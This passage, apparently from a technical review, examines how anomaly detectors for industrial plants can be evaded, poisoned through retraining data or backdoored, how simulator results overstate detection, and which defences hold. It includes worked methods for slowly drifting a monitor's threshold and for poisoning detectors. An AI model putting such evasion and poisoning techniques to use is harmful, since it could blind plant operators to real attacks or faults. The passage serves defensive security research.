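| Cumulative sum | 35 mm | About 10 hours |

If the tank overflows 300 millimetres above its normal level, the second test gives the operators about ten hours to notice the problem some other way. Judged by recall, the two tests would look equally useless. Erba and Tippenhauer report that experiments by Urbina and colleagues also found that tests with a memory performed better than tests without one.

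The damage measure is harder to apply to a neural network. The limit for the tank follows from simple algebra, but for a network, researchers would normally have to search for the worst hidden attack, as the reinforcement-learning program does. Because the search may miss that attack, the damage it finds may be less than the maximum, which is what an operator needs to know.

The limit also depends on the detector having some readings that the attacker cannot falsify. In the tank, the genuine flow readings restrict what level the attacker can plausibly report. An attacker who also falsified the flow readings could make all the readings agree while filling the tank at any speed. Urbina and colleagues' pressure predictor, which failed against frozen readings, used a cumulative sum but checked one sensor only against that sensor's own past readings. Once the attacker had frozen the sensor, its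 readings no longer depended on the real pressure, so accumulating errors over time did not help.

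## What if the training data are corrupted?

Most of the attackers described so far had to falsify readings for as long as they wanted to stay hidden. An attacker who corrupts the training data can falsify readings in advance, so that the monitor later accepts an attack or a fault as normal. In experiments, this ranged from very easy to nearly impossible, depending on the type of detector and what the attacker wanted it to accept.

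### Why monitors keep learning

Pumps wear, filters clog and operators change flow rates, so a model trained on last year's readings gradually stops matching the plant. Engineers call this concept drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The drift between them was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless.

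The usual remedy is to retrain on recent readings. Nobody can label them all by hand, since even the small SWaT water testbed produces about 4.4 million values a day. A simple substitute for labeling is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps out obvious attacks but lets in any that are too subtle to trigger an alarm.

### How an alarm threshold drifts

Suppose a monitor takes hourly readings of a bearing's temperature and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5 °C from the running average, which starts at 60 °C. After each reading that raises no alarm, the monitor moves the average 1/720 of the way towards that reading, which gives it a memory of roughly a month. An attacker who controls the thermometer wants the monitor to accept 72 °C.

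The attacker always reports a temperature 5 °C above the current average, the highest value that passes. Each false reading raises the average by 5/720, or about 0.007 °C, and the alarm threshold rises with it:

| Day | Average | Highest accepted reading | Does 72 °C raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 °C | 65.0 °C | Yes |
| 14 | 62.3 °C | 67.3 °C | Yes |
| 28 | 64.7 °C | 69.7 °C | Yes |
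| 42 | 67.0 °C | 72.0 °C | No |

After six weeks the bearing can really run at 72 °C, and the monitor will accept the true reading. By then the attacker must keep normal readings from getting through, because 60 °C would be 7 °C below the new average and would set off the alarm, unless the monitor checks only for high temperatures. An engineer looking at a graph might still notice the climb and inspect the bearing, since rising temperature is a common sign of wear.

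Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that if the alarm distance is r and the monitor holds n readings in memory, i false readings can shift this kind of detector's average by at most r·i/n. If the monitor instead keeps all its data and weights it equally, the shift is at most r·ln(1 + i/n), where n is the number of readings before the attack began. Shifting the average by 7 °C, or 1.4r, would then take at least three months if the monitor started with a month of data, and at least three years if it started with a year. But such a monitor also adapts more and more slowly to real wear, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

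A stronger limit applies if only a share ν of the training readings is false and the monitor keeps accepting the genuine ones. The genuine readings pull the average back until they offset the false ones, so the expected shift can never exceed r·ν/(1 − ν). In the bearing example, with a fifth of the readings false, this limit is 1.25 °C, however long the attack lasts.

Kloft and Laskov checked this formula on recorded web traffic, where it predicted that one attack would need 15.2% of the training data. The attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. However, the limit doesn't help with a single compromised thermometer, because all of its readings are false.

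### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Most plant detectors compare several sensors, which should make drift harder to hide. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tested this on SWaT data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings. Their attacker controls one sensor and knows both the model and its retraining schedule. The controller and the detector receive the same false value, as they would if someone replaced the level gauge on a remote tank but could not enter the control network.

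The researchers simulated seven attacks that falsify a tank's level and tried two ways of poisoning the detector's training data so that it would miss them. The simpler method starts from normal readings and moves towards those of the planned attack, each time taking the largest step that raises no alarm and then letting the detector retrain. The other method works backwards through the training process to calculate which change in the poisoned readings would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

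The simpler method worked better on the SWaT data. It succeeded with all seven attacks against a detector that read two time steps at once, and needed between 1 and 11 poisoning samples. Each sample was a stretch of readings long enough to imitate the plant's normal cycle. Against a detector that read 30 steps, the method succeeded with six attacks and needed 5 to 39 samples. The remaining attack, a slow false fall in one tank's level, did not succeed within the limit of 300 rounds.

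The alarm threshold made a large difference. That slow attack failed only because the researchers had tightened the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where each sensor's normal range is 1. At 0.2, one or two samples were enough. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT, so the default of 0.2 was four times looser than necessary, which explains part of the attackers' success.

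The experiments also favoured the attacker because the detectors modelled only three or four signals and the researchers used recordings instead of a running plant. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the detector had training data. Supplying that much data would take a long time, during which natural changes in the process could undo the poisoning or an operator could notice it.

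A year earlier, two of the same researchers had reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a similar detector for ten attacks recorded on SWaT. They succeeded with four, and only after making the attacks smaller. Adding two related sensors blocked three of the four, and halving the threshold blocked the other. But in the later experiment, poisoning succeeded for two of the blocked attacks, using the same four signals and as little as one poisoning sample.

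The difference probably comes from the size of the attacks. Most of the recorded attacks pushed a reading far beyond anything in the training data, in one case to 1.8 times the sensor's normal maximum. In the later experiment, the researchers simulated more moderate attacks by altering normal readings. Tests on artificial signals in both papers showed that a detector learns to accept a false value much more easily when the value lies within the sensor's usual range. An attacker can therefore probably teach a detector to accept an ordinary level at the wrong moment, but would struggle to teach it to accept a level the tank has never reached.

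Recordings also leave out how the plant reacts to false readings. If a tank's gauge reads too high, the controller drains the tank, and the flow meters record the change. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore added a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, and report that it highlighted the challenges of poisoning a process under active control. A false reading from a thermometer that feeds only a monitor causes no such reaction, so condition monitoring may be easier to poison than process control.

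### Attack data in the archive

Engineers also train detectors on archived data, which may already contain attacks. Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 detectors on SWaT after contaminating the normal training data by 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%. They added either randomly chosen attack readings or the attack readings closest to the normal average. In a separate test, they added random noise to normal readings.

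This contamination could represent an intruder's work or an honest mistake, such as a data export that includes hours when the plant was under attack. The researchers did not optimise it against any detector, so the results probably understate what a skilled attacker could do.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The last column gives each detector's lowest score under any of the contaminations:

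| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 time steps | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training data | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training data | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing one time step | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
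| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fit to the data's main patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to groups of similar readings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it by random splits | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 |

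The five detectors that scored best with clean training data lost the most when the data were contaminated. With 1% contamination, about 2,800 attack readings among 277,000 normal ones, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.34. It accepts any reading that has five close neighbours in the training data, so a handful of attack readings there can make it accept a similar attack later. PCA summarises the whole dataset in a few patterns, and contaminating 1% of the data hardly changes them.

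The test may exaggerate the damage to detectors that rely on neighbours. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers split the data at random, so readings taken seconds apart during the same attack could be in both the training and test data. A contaminated detector might still catch an attack unlike those in its archive. The test may also understate the damage, because the researchers set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have.

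A detector can be stable under contamination and still detect attacks poorly. The isolation forest's performance didn't drop, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data, and PCA missed 31%. PCA's stability may not extend to deliberate attacks, since Ozbek and colleagues cite research outside industrial control in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors in particular. The added noise did little harm to any detector, but it was small and random, unlike a deliberate drift.

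### A backdoor in a fault detector

Contamination usually lowers a detector's score on a clean test, so a careful buyer could notice it. A backdoor is harder to find because it works only when its trigger is present. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that finds voltage faults on a simulated local power grid, the IEEE 123-bus test feeder. The model converts the grid's readings and short text descriptions of the grid's possible states into lists of numbers, then picks the description that best matches the readings.

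A separate neural network learns to generate the trigger, a small change to the readings. The attacker adds it to a share of the normal training examples and keeps their correct label, "no fault", so someone checking the labels would find no errors. The model learns to associate the trigger with a healthy grid. When the attacker later adds the trigger to readings from a real fault, the model should report no fault.

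Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack works when 10% of the training samples carry the trigger, and works better with more. The size of the effect is unclear because they plot the model's F1 scores on triggered faults but do not state how many of these faults were classified as healthy. A low score could also mean that the model misclassified one fault as another. They also do not report how a clean model classifies the same altered readings, so part of the effect might be ordinary evasion, which needs no backdoor.

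The backdoored model had an accuracy of 0.84 on readings without the trigger, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. An operator who required at least 0.80 would accept it, and would normally have no clean version for comparison. Testing on more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of it would contain the trigger.

### Who could plant the data?

A supplier has the best opportunity to corrupt the training data, because it may choose the data, write the training code and deliver the finished model. It may also sell the sensors. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors usually share a location and a supply chain, so an attacker who can corrupt one can often corrupt its backups too.

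Several operators may also pool data to train one model, as airlines with the same engine might. If the detector is based on an average, the limit from Kloft and Laskov implies that a corrupt operator who supplies 5% of the data could shift the average by at most about 5% of the alarm distance. But the results from Ozbek and colleagues suggest that corrupting just 1% of the data could badly damage a nearest-neighbour detector, and every operator that used the shared model would be affected.

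In federated learning, each operator trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to a coordinator, who averages them. This protects commercial secrets but prevents the coordinator from inspecting the data. Federated learning also removes the limit on an attacker's influence, because a participant can send a change of any size. With ten participants, an attacker can cancel the effect of averaging by multiplying their change by ten. The coordinator can cap the size of each change, but a patient attacker could stay below the cap. Jean and Kuniyilh assume that compromised grid nodes can take part in training, but they did not test federated learning.

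### What can data checks catch?

Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since the plant signed it. They would reveal an intruder's later edits to the historian, one of the routes Ozbek and colleagues describe. They would not expose a compromised sensor, because the plant would sign its false readings along with the genuine ones. They also would not catch an authentic recording of an attack that someone had filed as normal.

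Operators can also test each retrained model on a fixed set of clean readings and known faults before it goes live. In the bearing example, the operator would only have to check whether 72 °C still raises an alarm. The nearest-neighbour detector's fall from 0.85 to 0.34 would also be obvious, provided the attacker could not reach the source of the test data. The test covers only the faults in the set, and a model with a backdoor would pass it. The normal readings in the set also become outdated as the machine ages, so engineers have to replace them with newer data that may itself be corrupt.

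Kloft and Laskov suggest switching off retraining when the false alarm rate exceeds a limit, and a limit of 0.5% was practical on their web traffic. This works when a shifted model starts to reject genuine readings, so it doesn't help if the attacker controls every reading from the sensor and there are no genuine ones to reject.

Other measures slow poisoning. Longer windows generally forced the attacker to use more poisoned data, and lengthening the autoencoder's window from one time step to 40 reduced its F1 score on SWaT only from 0.846 to 0.824. Kravchik and colleagues also ran a short-window and a long-window detector side by side on artificial signals. The attacker needed 8 and 5 poisoning samples, respectively, to get a large attack past each detector alone, but 62 to get it past both together.

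Jean and Kuniyilh did not test any defence against their backdoor. The attacker has to insert the trigger into live readings, so an operator who cannot find a backdoor in the model can still make the trigger hard to deliver.

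## Do simulator results hold in a real plant?

Detection rates measured in a simulator mostly do not hold in a real plant. In two direct comparisons, most detectors did much worse on real equipment, although some simple statistical methods did nearly as well as in simulation. Researchers have tested many attacks and defences only in simulation, so the gap affects much of what they know about both.

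The comparison that deals with attacks is an October 2026 preprint by Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. He ran the same 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, which has 53 channels of readings and commands, and on a real 143-channel test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Engineers use such loops to study equipment for sodium-cooled reactors. Blakely does not name the loop he used, but *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) describes one at Argonne that imitates such a reactor at up to 1,200 °F (about 650 °C) without radioactive material.

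### How many false alarms can operators accept?

A false-alarm budget is easier to judge as a daily workload than as a percentage. Both of Blakely's processes supply a sample every 30 seconds, so a detector that checks every sample runs 2,880 times a day on each process. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal samples, the operators get about three false alarms a day per process. At 1% they get about 29, more than one an hour.

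Blakely reports his main results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would still produce more than 1,000 false alarms a year. At a plant that suffers one attack a year, nearly every alarm would be false. His April 2026 plan, in the slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, listed rates of 1% and 5%. A 5% rate would produce 144 false alarms a day.

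To apply the false-alarm budget, the evaluator sets the threshold so that at most one normal sample in 1,000 scores above it, then counts how many disturbed samples do. The budget limits the share of scores that are false alarms, so detectors that produce scores less often raise fewer of them. The LSTM produced about one score for every 20 samples, and at 0.1% it would raise a false alarm about once a week, which makes the test stricter for it in practice.

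### The same attacks on two processes

Blakely altered recordings of normal operation and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered recordings would flag the altered ones. Each alteration, which he calls a disturbance, imitates something an attacker might do, such as making a sensor drift. He derived nine disturbances from a hazard analysis of the sodium facility. Two need equipment that the simulated plant lacks, so he applied only the other seven to recordings from both the facility and the simulation.

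An error of 5 °C might be trivial in one plant and alarming in another, so Blakely scales each disturbance to the channel it alters. He draws its size from

x = ℓ + S·b

where ℓ is the bottom of the channel's permitted range, S is the width of that range and b is a random number, normally between 0 and 1. Four severity tiers draw b in different ways. For a thermometer with a permitted range of 200 to 260 °C, an average of 230 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, they would work out roughly as follows:

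| Tier | How the values spread | Thermometer example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As in normal operation | Mostly 224 to 236 °C |
| 2 | More widely, but inside the range | Mostly 210 to 250 °C |
| 3 | Mostly near the limits of the range | Near 200 or 260 °C |
| 4 | Mostly near the limits of a wider range | Near 170 or 290 °C |

In the main runs, the software moved tier 4 values back inside the permitted range, which made that tier milder than its definition. Blakely concentrates on tier 2 because its values are often far from normal but never cross a limit, so they don't trigger a simple, inexpensive limit alarm.

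The detectors belong to four families. The classical ones use established statistics, such as PCA and the isolation forest. The neural ones are an autoencoder and the LSTM, which forecasts the next readings. Dependency detectors look for broken relationships between channels, and causal detectors try to learn which channels influence which. Each cell below gives the share of disturbed samples that the family's best detector flagged at tier 2 and a 0.1% budget, first on the simulator and then on the real plant:

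| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
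| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| Replay of earlier readings | Zero on both | Zero on both | Zero on both | Zero on both |
| Several thermocouples moved together | Plant only: 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Sensors pinned at an abnormal value | Plant only: 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

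The neural detectors did worst on the real plant. Their average rate over the seven shared disturbances fell from 0.49 in the simulator to 0.04 in the plant. The causal family's rate fell from 0.83 to 0.29, and the dependency family's from 0.69 to 0.15. The classical family's rate fell only from 0.86 to 0.72, and the flow oscillation accounted for the entire drop.

A plant with the right classical detectors would therefore have nearly matched the simulator results. But the table shows only the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance, and an operator can't know in advance which one will be best. Running all four, each at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, could produce up to 12 false alarms a day instead of three.

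As in the water testbeds, a low detection rate per sample can still be enough to alert an operator. If a detector scores all 120 samples in an hour, a rate of 0.12 produces about 14 flags in an hour of attack, compared with one every eight hours in normal operation. A rate of 0.01 produces about one flag, which looks like a routine false alarm.

No detector family detected replay at this budget on either process. The replayed readings were genuine, and the detectors had trained on the same recordings. In the water testbeds, conflicts between old and live readings exposed partial replay. These conflicts are probably smaller in the sodium loop, where 96.4% of the labelled stretches of the record show steady operation and readings from different hours are similar.

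The simulator gave a better indication of which detectors would do relatively well. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs changed order between the two processes. The evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce this much agreement about one time in 41 or one time in six, depending on how the results are combined. Blakely claims only a positive association. An engineer might use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but not to promise a detection rate.

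### Why some detectors miss a constant error

One of the classical detectors, the change-point detector, scores how fast readings change. It combines the difference between consecutive readings, the change in that difference and the recent variance. Suppose an attacker adds 5 °C to every reading from a thermometer. The difference between two consecutive readings becomes

(xₜ + 5) − (xₜ₋₁ + 5) = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

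and the false 5 °C cancels out. True readings of 230.0, 230.3 and 230.1 become 235.0, 235.3 and 235.1, and both series rise by 0.3 and then fall by 0.2. The variance doesn't change either, so the detector can't see the offset, however large it is. The start of the offset would cause one jump, but an attacker could avoid that by introducing it gradually.

Blakely measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a disturbed sample scores higher than a normal one. When he shifted related channels on the real plant by a fixed amount, the change-point detector's AUC was 0.500 at all four tiers, no better than chance.

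Pinning a sensor at a fixed value lowered the change-point detector's AUC to about 0.44. A healthy sensor always shows some noise, so the detector gave the pinned readings lower anomaly scores than normal ones. PCA, which compares levels, perfectly separated the same pinned readings from normal ones. The change-point detector still had a perfect AUC on four other disturbances. An operator therefore needs detectors that measure different things, which a detection rate averaged over many attacks would not show.

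### Other explanations for the gap

Blakely cannot say how much of the drop comes from the simulation, because the two processes also differ in type. One is a chemical plant and the other is a sodium loop. He altered only temperatures, pressures, flows and similar channels on both, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the problem.

The fixed settings may also have hurt some detectors more on the larger process. To save computing time, the causal detectors and one dependency detector received only 20 to 30 channels, about half of the simulator's but a fifth or less of the plant's, so they could not detect attacks on the instruments left out. The autoencoder compressed each process into four numbers, while PCA kept enough patterns to explain 95% of the variation. Blakely did not tune any of the neural settings, so better ones might have recovered some of the lost performance.

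The test periods lay inside the training period, and Blakely set the alarm thresholds on data the detectors had already seen. In service, a detector processes new data, and drift in the plant would probably cause more false alarms than the budget allows. Blakely did not measure how much this affected each family.

Blakely also added the disturbances to existing recordings, so no controller reacted to them, and he did not optimise them against any detector. In the concealment experiments, attackers who optimised against a detector hid much better. The record contains no startups or shutdowns, where Blakely would expect neural networks to have the advantage because they can learn how normal behaviour changes. Nobody has yet replicated the study. Anthropic's Claude wrote and revised the study's analysis software, which Blakely says he reviewed and verified.

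### Thirty detectors on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) found a similar gap with ordinary faults instead of attacks. The team compared 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a small distillation plant in Germany that the team ran with three different liquids. The average F1 score fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the plant, where no method exceeded 0.718 on any liquid.

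Simulator results may not hold in a real plant for three reasons. Faults in the simulator appear as sudden, lasting steps, while a real pipe clogs slowly. Noise from the real sensors was 5 to 20 times greater than in the simulator. Real controllers also compensate for faults, which hides them. If a pipe starts to clog, for example, the controller opens a valve further, so the flow reading stays normal and only the valve position changes.

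Both comparisons suggest that simulators overstate detection, but their results differ on neural networks. In the distillation plant, the best deep method for each liquid averaged 0.624 and the best classical one 0.562. One likely reason is that Hartung and colleagues tuned every method, with a limit of 24 hours each. They also picked the best of 26 deep methods but the best of only four classical ones, which favours the deep ones. Their own *Supporting Information*, posted in February 2026, describes PCA as often equal to or better than more complex methods. It is therefore still unclear which family works best in real plants.

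An earlier benchmark by the same group shows how easy the simulated test can be. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 neural methods, and all of them had an F1 above 0.90. One of them, an untrained network, scored 0.933 and ranked eleventh.

Researchers kept using the simulator because companies rarely share plant data. According to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), its output had been the only large dataset for training detectors on chemical processes. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (*NoBOOM*, 2025) have since published data from several laboratory and pilot plants and from a running process at the chemical company BASF. They consider simulated data generally inadequate as a replacement for real data.

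### What the public attack datasets leave out

Data from physical testbeds avoid some of a simulator's flaws, but each dataset covers only some kinds of attack. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and a third industrial testbed, HAI. They split the recordings into windows of 60 samples and measured how strongly each showed drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching.

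Attacks in HAI showed strong spikes and drift, while those in WADI differed little from normal operation on these measures. In SWaT, the typical largest jump in a window fell from 0.216 standard deviations in normal operation to 0.032 under attack, because many attacks froze readings. A detector built on rates of change might therefore do well on HAI and badly on SWaT, and a paper that used only one of these datasets would not show the difference.

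The same researchers trained a simple classifier on these measures. On SWaT, its class-averaged F1 was 85% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation and 38% when it also had to identify the type of behaviour. The researchers caution that this drop does not prove the classifier was missing attacks, because the second task is harder and they assigned the types by their own rule. The differences between the datasets are the stronger finding, although they concern the shape of the attacks rather than the damage they would do.

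### How scoring can inflate performance

An F1 score depends heavily on how common anomalies are in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalous samples and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If a quarter of the samples are anomalous, about 97% of its alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.93. If one sample in 1,000 is anomalous, only about 8% of the same detector's alarms are correct and its F1 is 0.15. The second case is much closer to what operators of a real plant would experience.

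When anomalies are very common, even a useless detector scores well. A detector that raises an alarm at every sample has perfect recall, and its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of samples that are anomalous. In the distillation tests with butanol, p was 41%, so such a detector would have a standard F1 of 0.58. Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 that penalises one alarm for covering several anomalies, which reduces the advantage of a constant alarm.

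The 2023 benchmark may show the same problem. Eight of the 27 methods, including the untrained network, had an identical F1 of 0.9333. A detector that flagged every sample would also score 0.9333 if seven-eighths of the samples were anomalous, so these methods may have achieved their best scores by flagging almost everything.

Many researchers also apply point adjustment before they calculate the F1 score. If a detector flags at least one sample during an anomaly, they count every sample of that anomaly as detected. They reason that one alarm may be enough for an operator to react in time. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raised the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

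The adjustment can make guessing look excellent, as *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives mathematically. Suppose 10% of a recording is anomalous, in stretches of 500 samples, and a detector flags 1% of all samples at random. It will flag at least one sample in a given stretch with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%:

| | Share of alarms that are correct | Recall | F1 |
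|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Long anomalies make this worse, because a random flag is more likely to hit them and each hit earns more credit. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a study in which random scores beat leading methods on most benchmarks after point adjustment, but did worst without it.

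For cases where one alarm per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies detected (recall) with the share of flagged samples that are anomalous (precision). The random detector above would score 0.18.

Newer measures can still mislead if researchers try many times and publish only the best result. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random detectors on six benchmarks. With one attempt, random detectors could not easily score well on any of the newer measures. Under affiliation-F1, random scores came within 10% of the best real detector's on at least a quarter of the recordings by the third attempt. For measures based on the same curve as the AUC, this took about 9 to 11 attempts. Extra attempts hardly changed the scores on measures based on precision and recall, with one exception.

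Even an accurate AUC can be high when a detector performs poorly at the threshold an operator would use, because it averages over all thresholds. For the pinned sensors in the sodium loop, Blakely reports an AUC of 0.965 out of a possible 1 for the autoencoder. At tier 2, with the threshold set to give three false alarms a day, the better of the two neural detectors flagged only 10% of the disturbed samples.

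## Which defences hold against an informed attacker?

No tested defence holds completely against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The best defences limit how far the attacker can push a reading or prediction by comparing it with something the attacker cannot alter. Training the model on attacks and screening for unusual readings both work very well against a fixed attack, but in the most direct comparison, each failed about half the time once the attacker adapted.

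### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on altered readings. At each training step, the software looks for the small change to the readings that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error:

θ_new = θ − λ·∇L(θ; x†, y)

Here θ is the list of weights, x† the altered readings, y the correct answer and λ the step size. This rule takes the gradient ∇L with respect to the weights, while the attacker takes it with respect to the readings. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives the rule in its general form, averaged over a batch of examples.

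Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *RobustPdM*, applied adversarial training to networks that predict the life of simulated C-MAPSS engines. Their strongest attack was projected gradient descent restarted from many random points. The average errors, in cycles, were:

| Network | Clean data, before training | Clean data, after | Under attack, before | Under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
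| CNN | 7.9 | 8.2 | 45.4 | 8.7 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 7.0 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 6.0 | 40.6 | 7.0 |

Performance on clean data was only 3% to 4% worse. Kundu and colleagues also propose their own version, which replaces the network's weights with rough approximations during training. They report a 54-fold gain in robustness, because one attack added 20.1 cycles of error to the CNN before this training and 0.37 after. They also call this version 11 times more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but their tables don't support that. Under the same attack, ordinary adversarial training left 0.54 cycles of added error.

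These results are good enough to raise doubts. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the attacks against the retrained networks, and attacks designed for the old networks may not work on the new ones. The researchers also argue that their version works partly because an attacker may not know about the approximation, but an informed attacker would.

Arunkumar and colleagues retrained a C-MAPSS network on attacked data, which raised its error on clean data from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles. Before retraining, a universal pattern caused false calls for immediate maintenance in 70.2% of healthy windows. Afterwards, the same pattern caused them in only 3.7%, but the figure rose to 48.5% when the attacker computed new changes against the retrained network.

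Defences tested on other data also depend on guessing the attack correctly. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested two kinds of adversarial training on household electricity use and on ten years of records from real hard disks. Adding attacked examples to the disk data cut the error under one attack from 0.25 days to 0.013. Much of that gain probably came from better training in general, because the error on clean data also fell, from 0.072 days to 0.013.

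Their other method disturbs the network's gradients, rather than the data, during training. When trained for medium-sized attacks, its two variants had errors of 0.125 and 0.142 days against the smallest attack, slightly worse than the 0.124 days with no defence. A defender therefore has to guess the size of an attack as well as its type.

### Screening for unusual readings

Operators can leave the model alone and put a filter in front of it. A common filter is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the normal average, allowing for how the sensors usually move together. For two sensors, with readings a and b in standard deviations from their averages and a correlation of r, the squared distance is

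D² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

Suppose two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by one standard deviation, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is about 1, which is ordinary. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, D² is 20. Checking each sensor separately would not distinguish the two cases.

On the engine data, this filter caught every window that carried the universal pattern and wrongly flagged only 1.9% of clean windows. Arunkumar and colleagues then let the attacker search for changes that stayed below the filter's threshold. The attacker found such a change in every window tried, and caused a false call for maintenance in 50.4% of healthy windows. The median undetected shift in predicted life was 54.1 cycles. The filter limits how unusual the readings look, but it puts no useful limit on how far the predicted life can shift, because the network reacts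 strongly to some combinations of readings that look ordinary.

Disagreement between models was an even weaker signal. The same researchers used three networks and raised an alarm when the networks' predictions differed too much. The universal pattern still succeeded in 23.5% of healthy windows, and an attacker who kept the three networks in agreement succeeded in 92.5%.

A defender can also train a classifier to recognise attacks. Jia and colleagues did this for the SWaT water testbed, using equal amounts of original and attacked data. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, recognised attacks 99% of the time when they were the same size as those it had trained on. After training on 10% changes to the sensors, however, it was right only half the time on 1% changes, no better than chance. It did much better when trained on 1% changes, recognising all four kinds of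 attack in the study, so defenders should start with the smallest attacks. Nobody in that experiment tried to evade the classifier, though. Its accuracy may also be less useful in practice, because wrongly flagging 1% of normal readings, at one reading a second, would give operators 864 false alarms a day.

Keeping the filter secret makes attacks harder. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that an attacker who doesn't know a linear detector's weights must use random noise, which needs larger changes and may not work. But an attacker who can submit inputs and see the resulting decisions can work out the detector's decision boundary. The defender can slow this down by randomising some decisions, and on a plant each probe also risks setting off an alarm. Secrecy protects less against someone who has copied the plant's data, because attacks computed on a substitute model trained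 on that data often work on the real one.

### Independent sensors and physical checks

A second sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with sets a much clearer limit on the error they can hide. Suppose two thermometers measure the same bearing once a minute, each with random errors of 0.5 °C. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, so an alarm set at 2.4 °C would give one false alarm a day. An attacker who controls one thermometer and can read the other can hide an error of up to 2.4 °C. Knowing how the alarm works does not raise that limit.

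Random errors in the difference between two thermometers mostly cancel over an hour, so an operator who uses the hourly average could lower the alarm threshold to about 0.2 °C without more false alarms. In practice, the thermometers would also drift apart as they aged, and the operator would have to allow for that or recalibrate them often. The thermometers also have to be independent. If both report through the same controller, an intruder there can alter both readings together.

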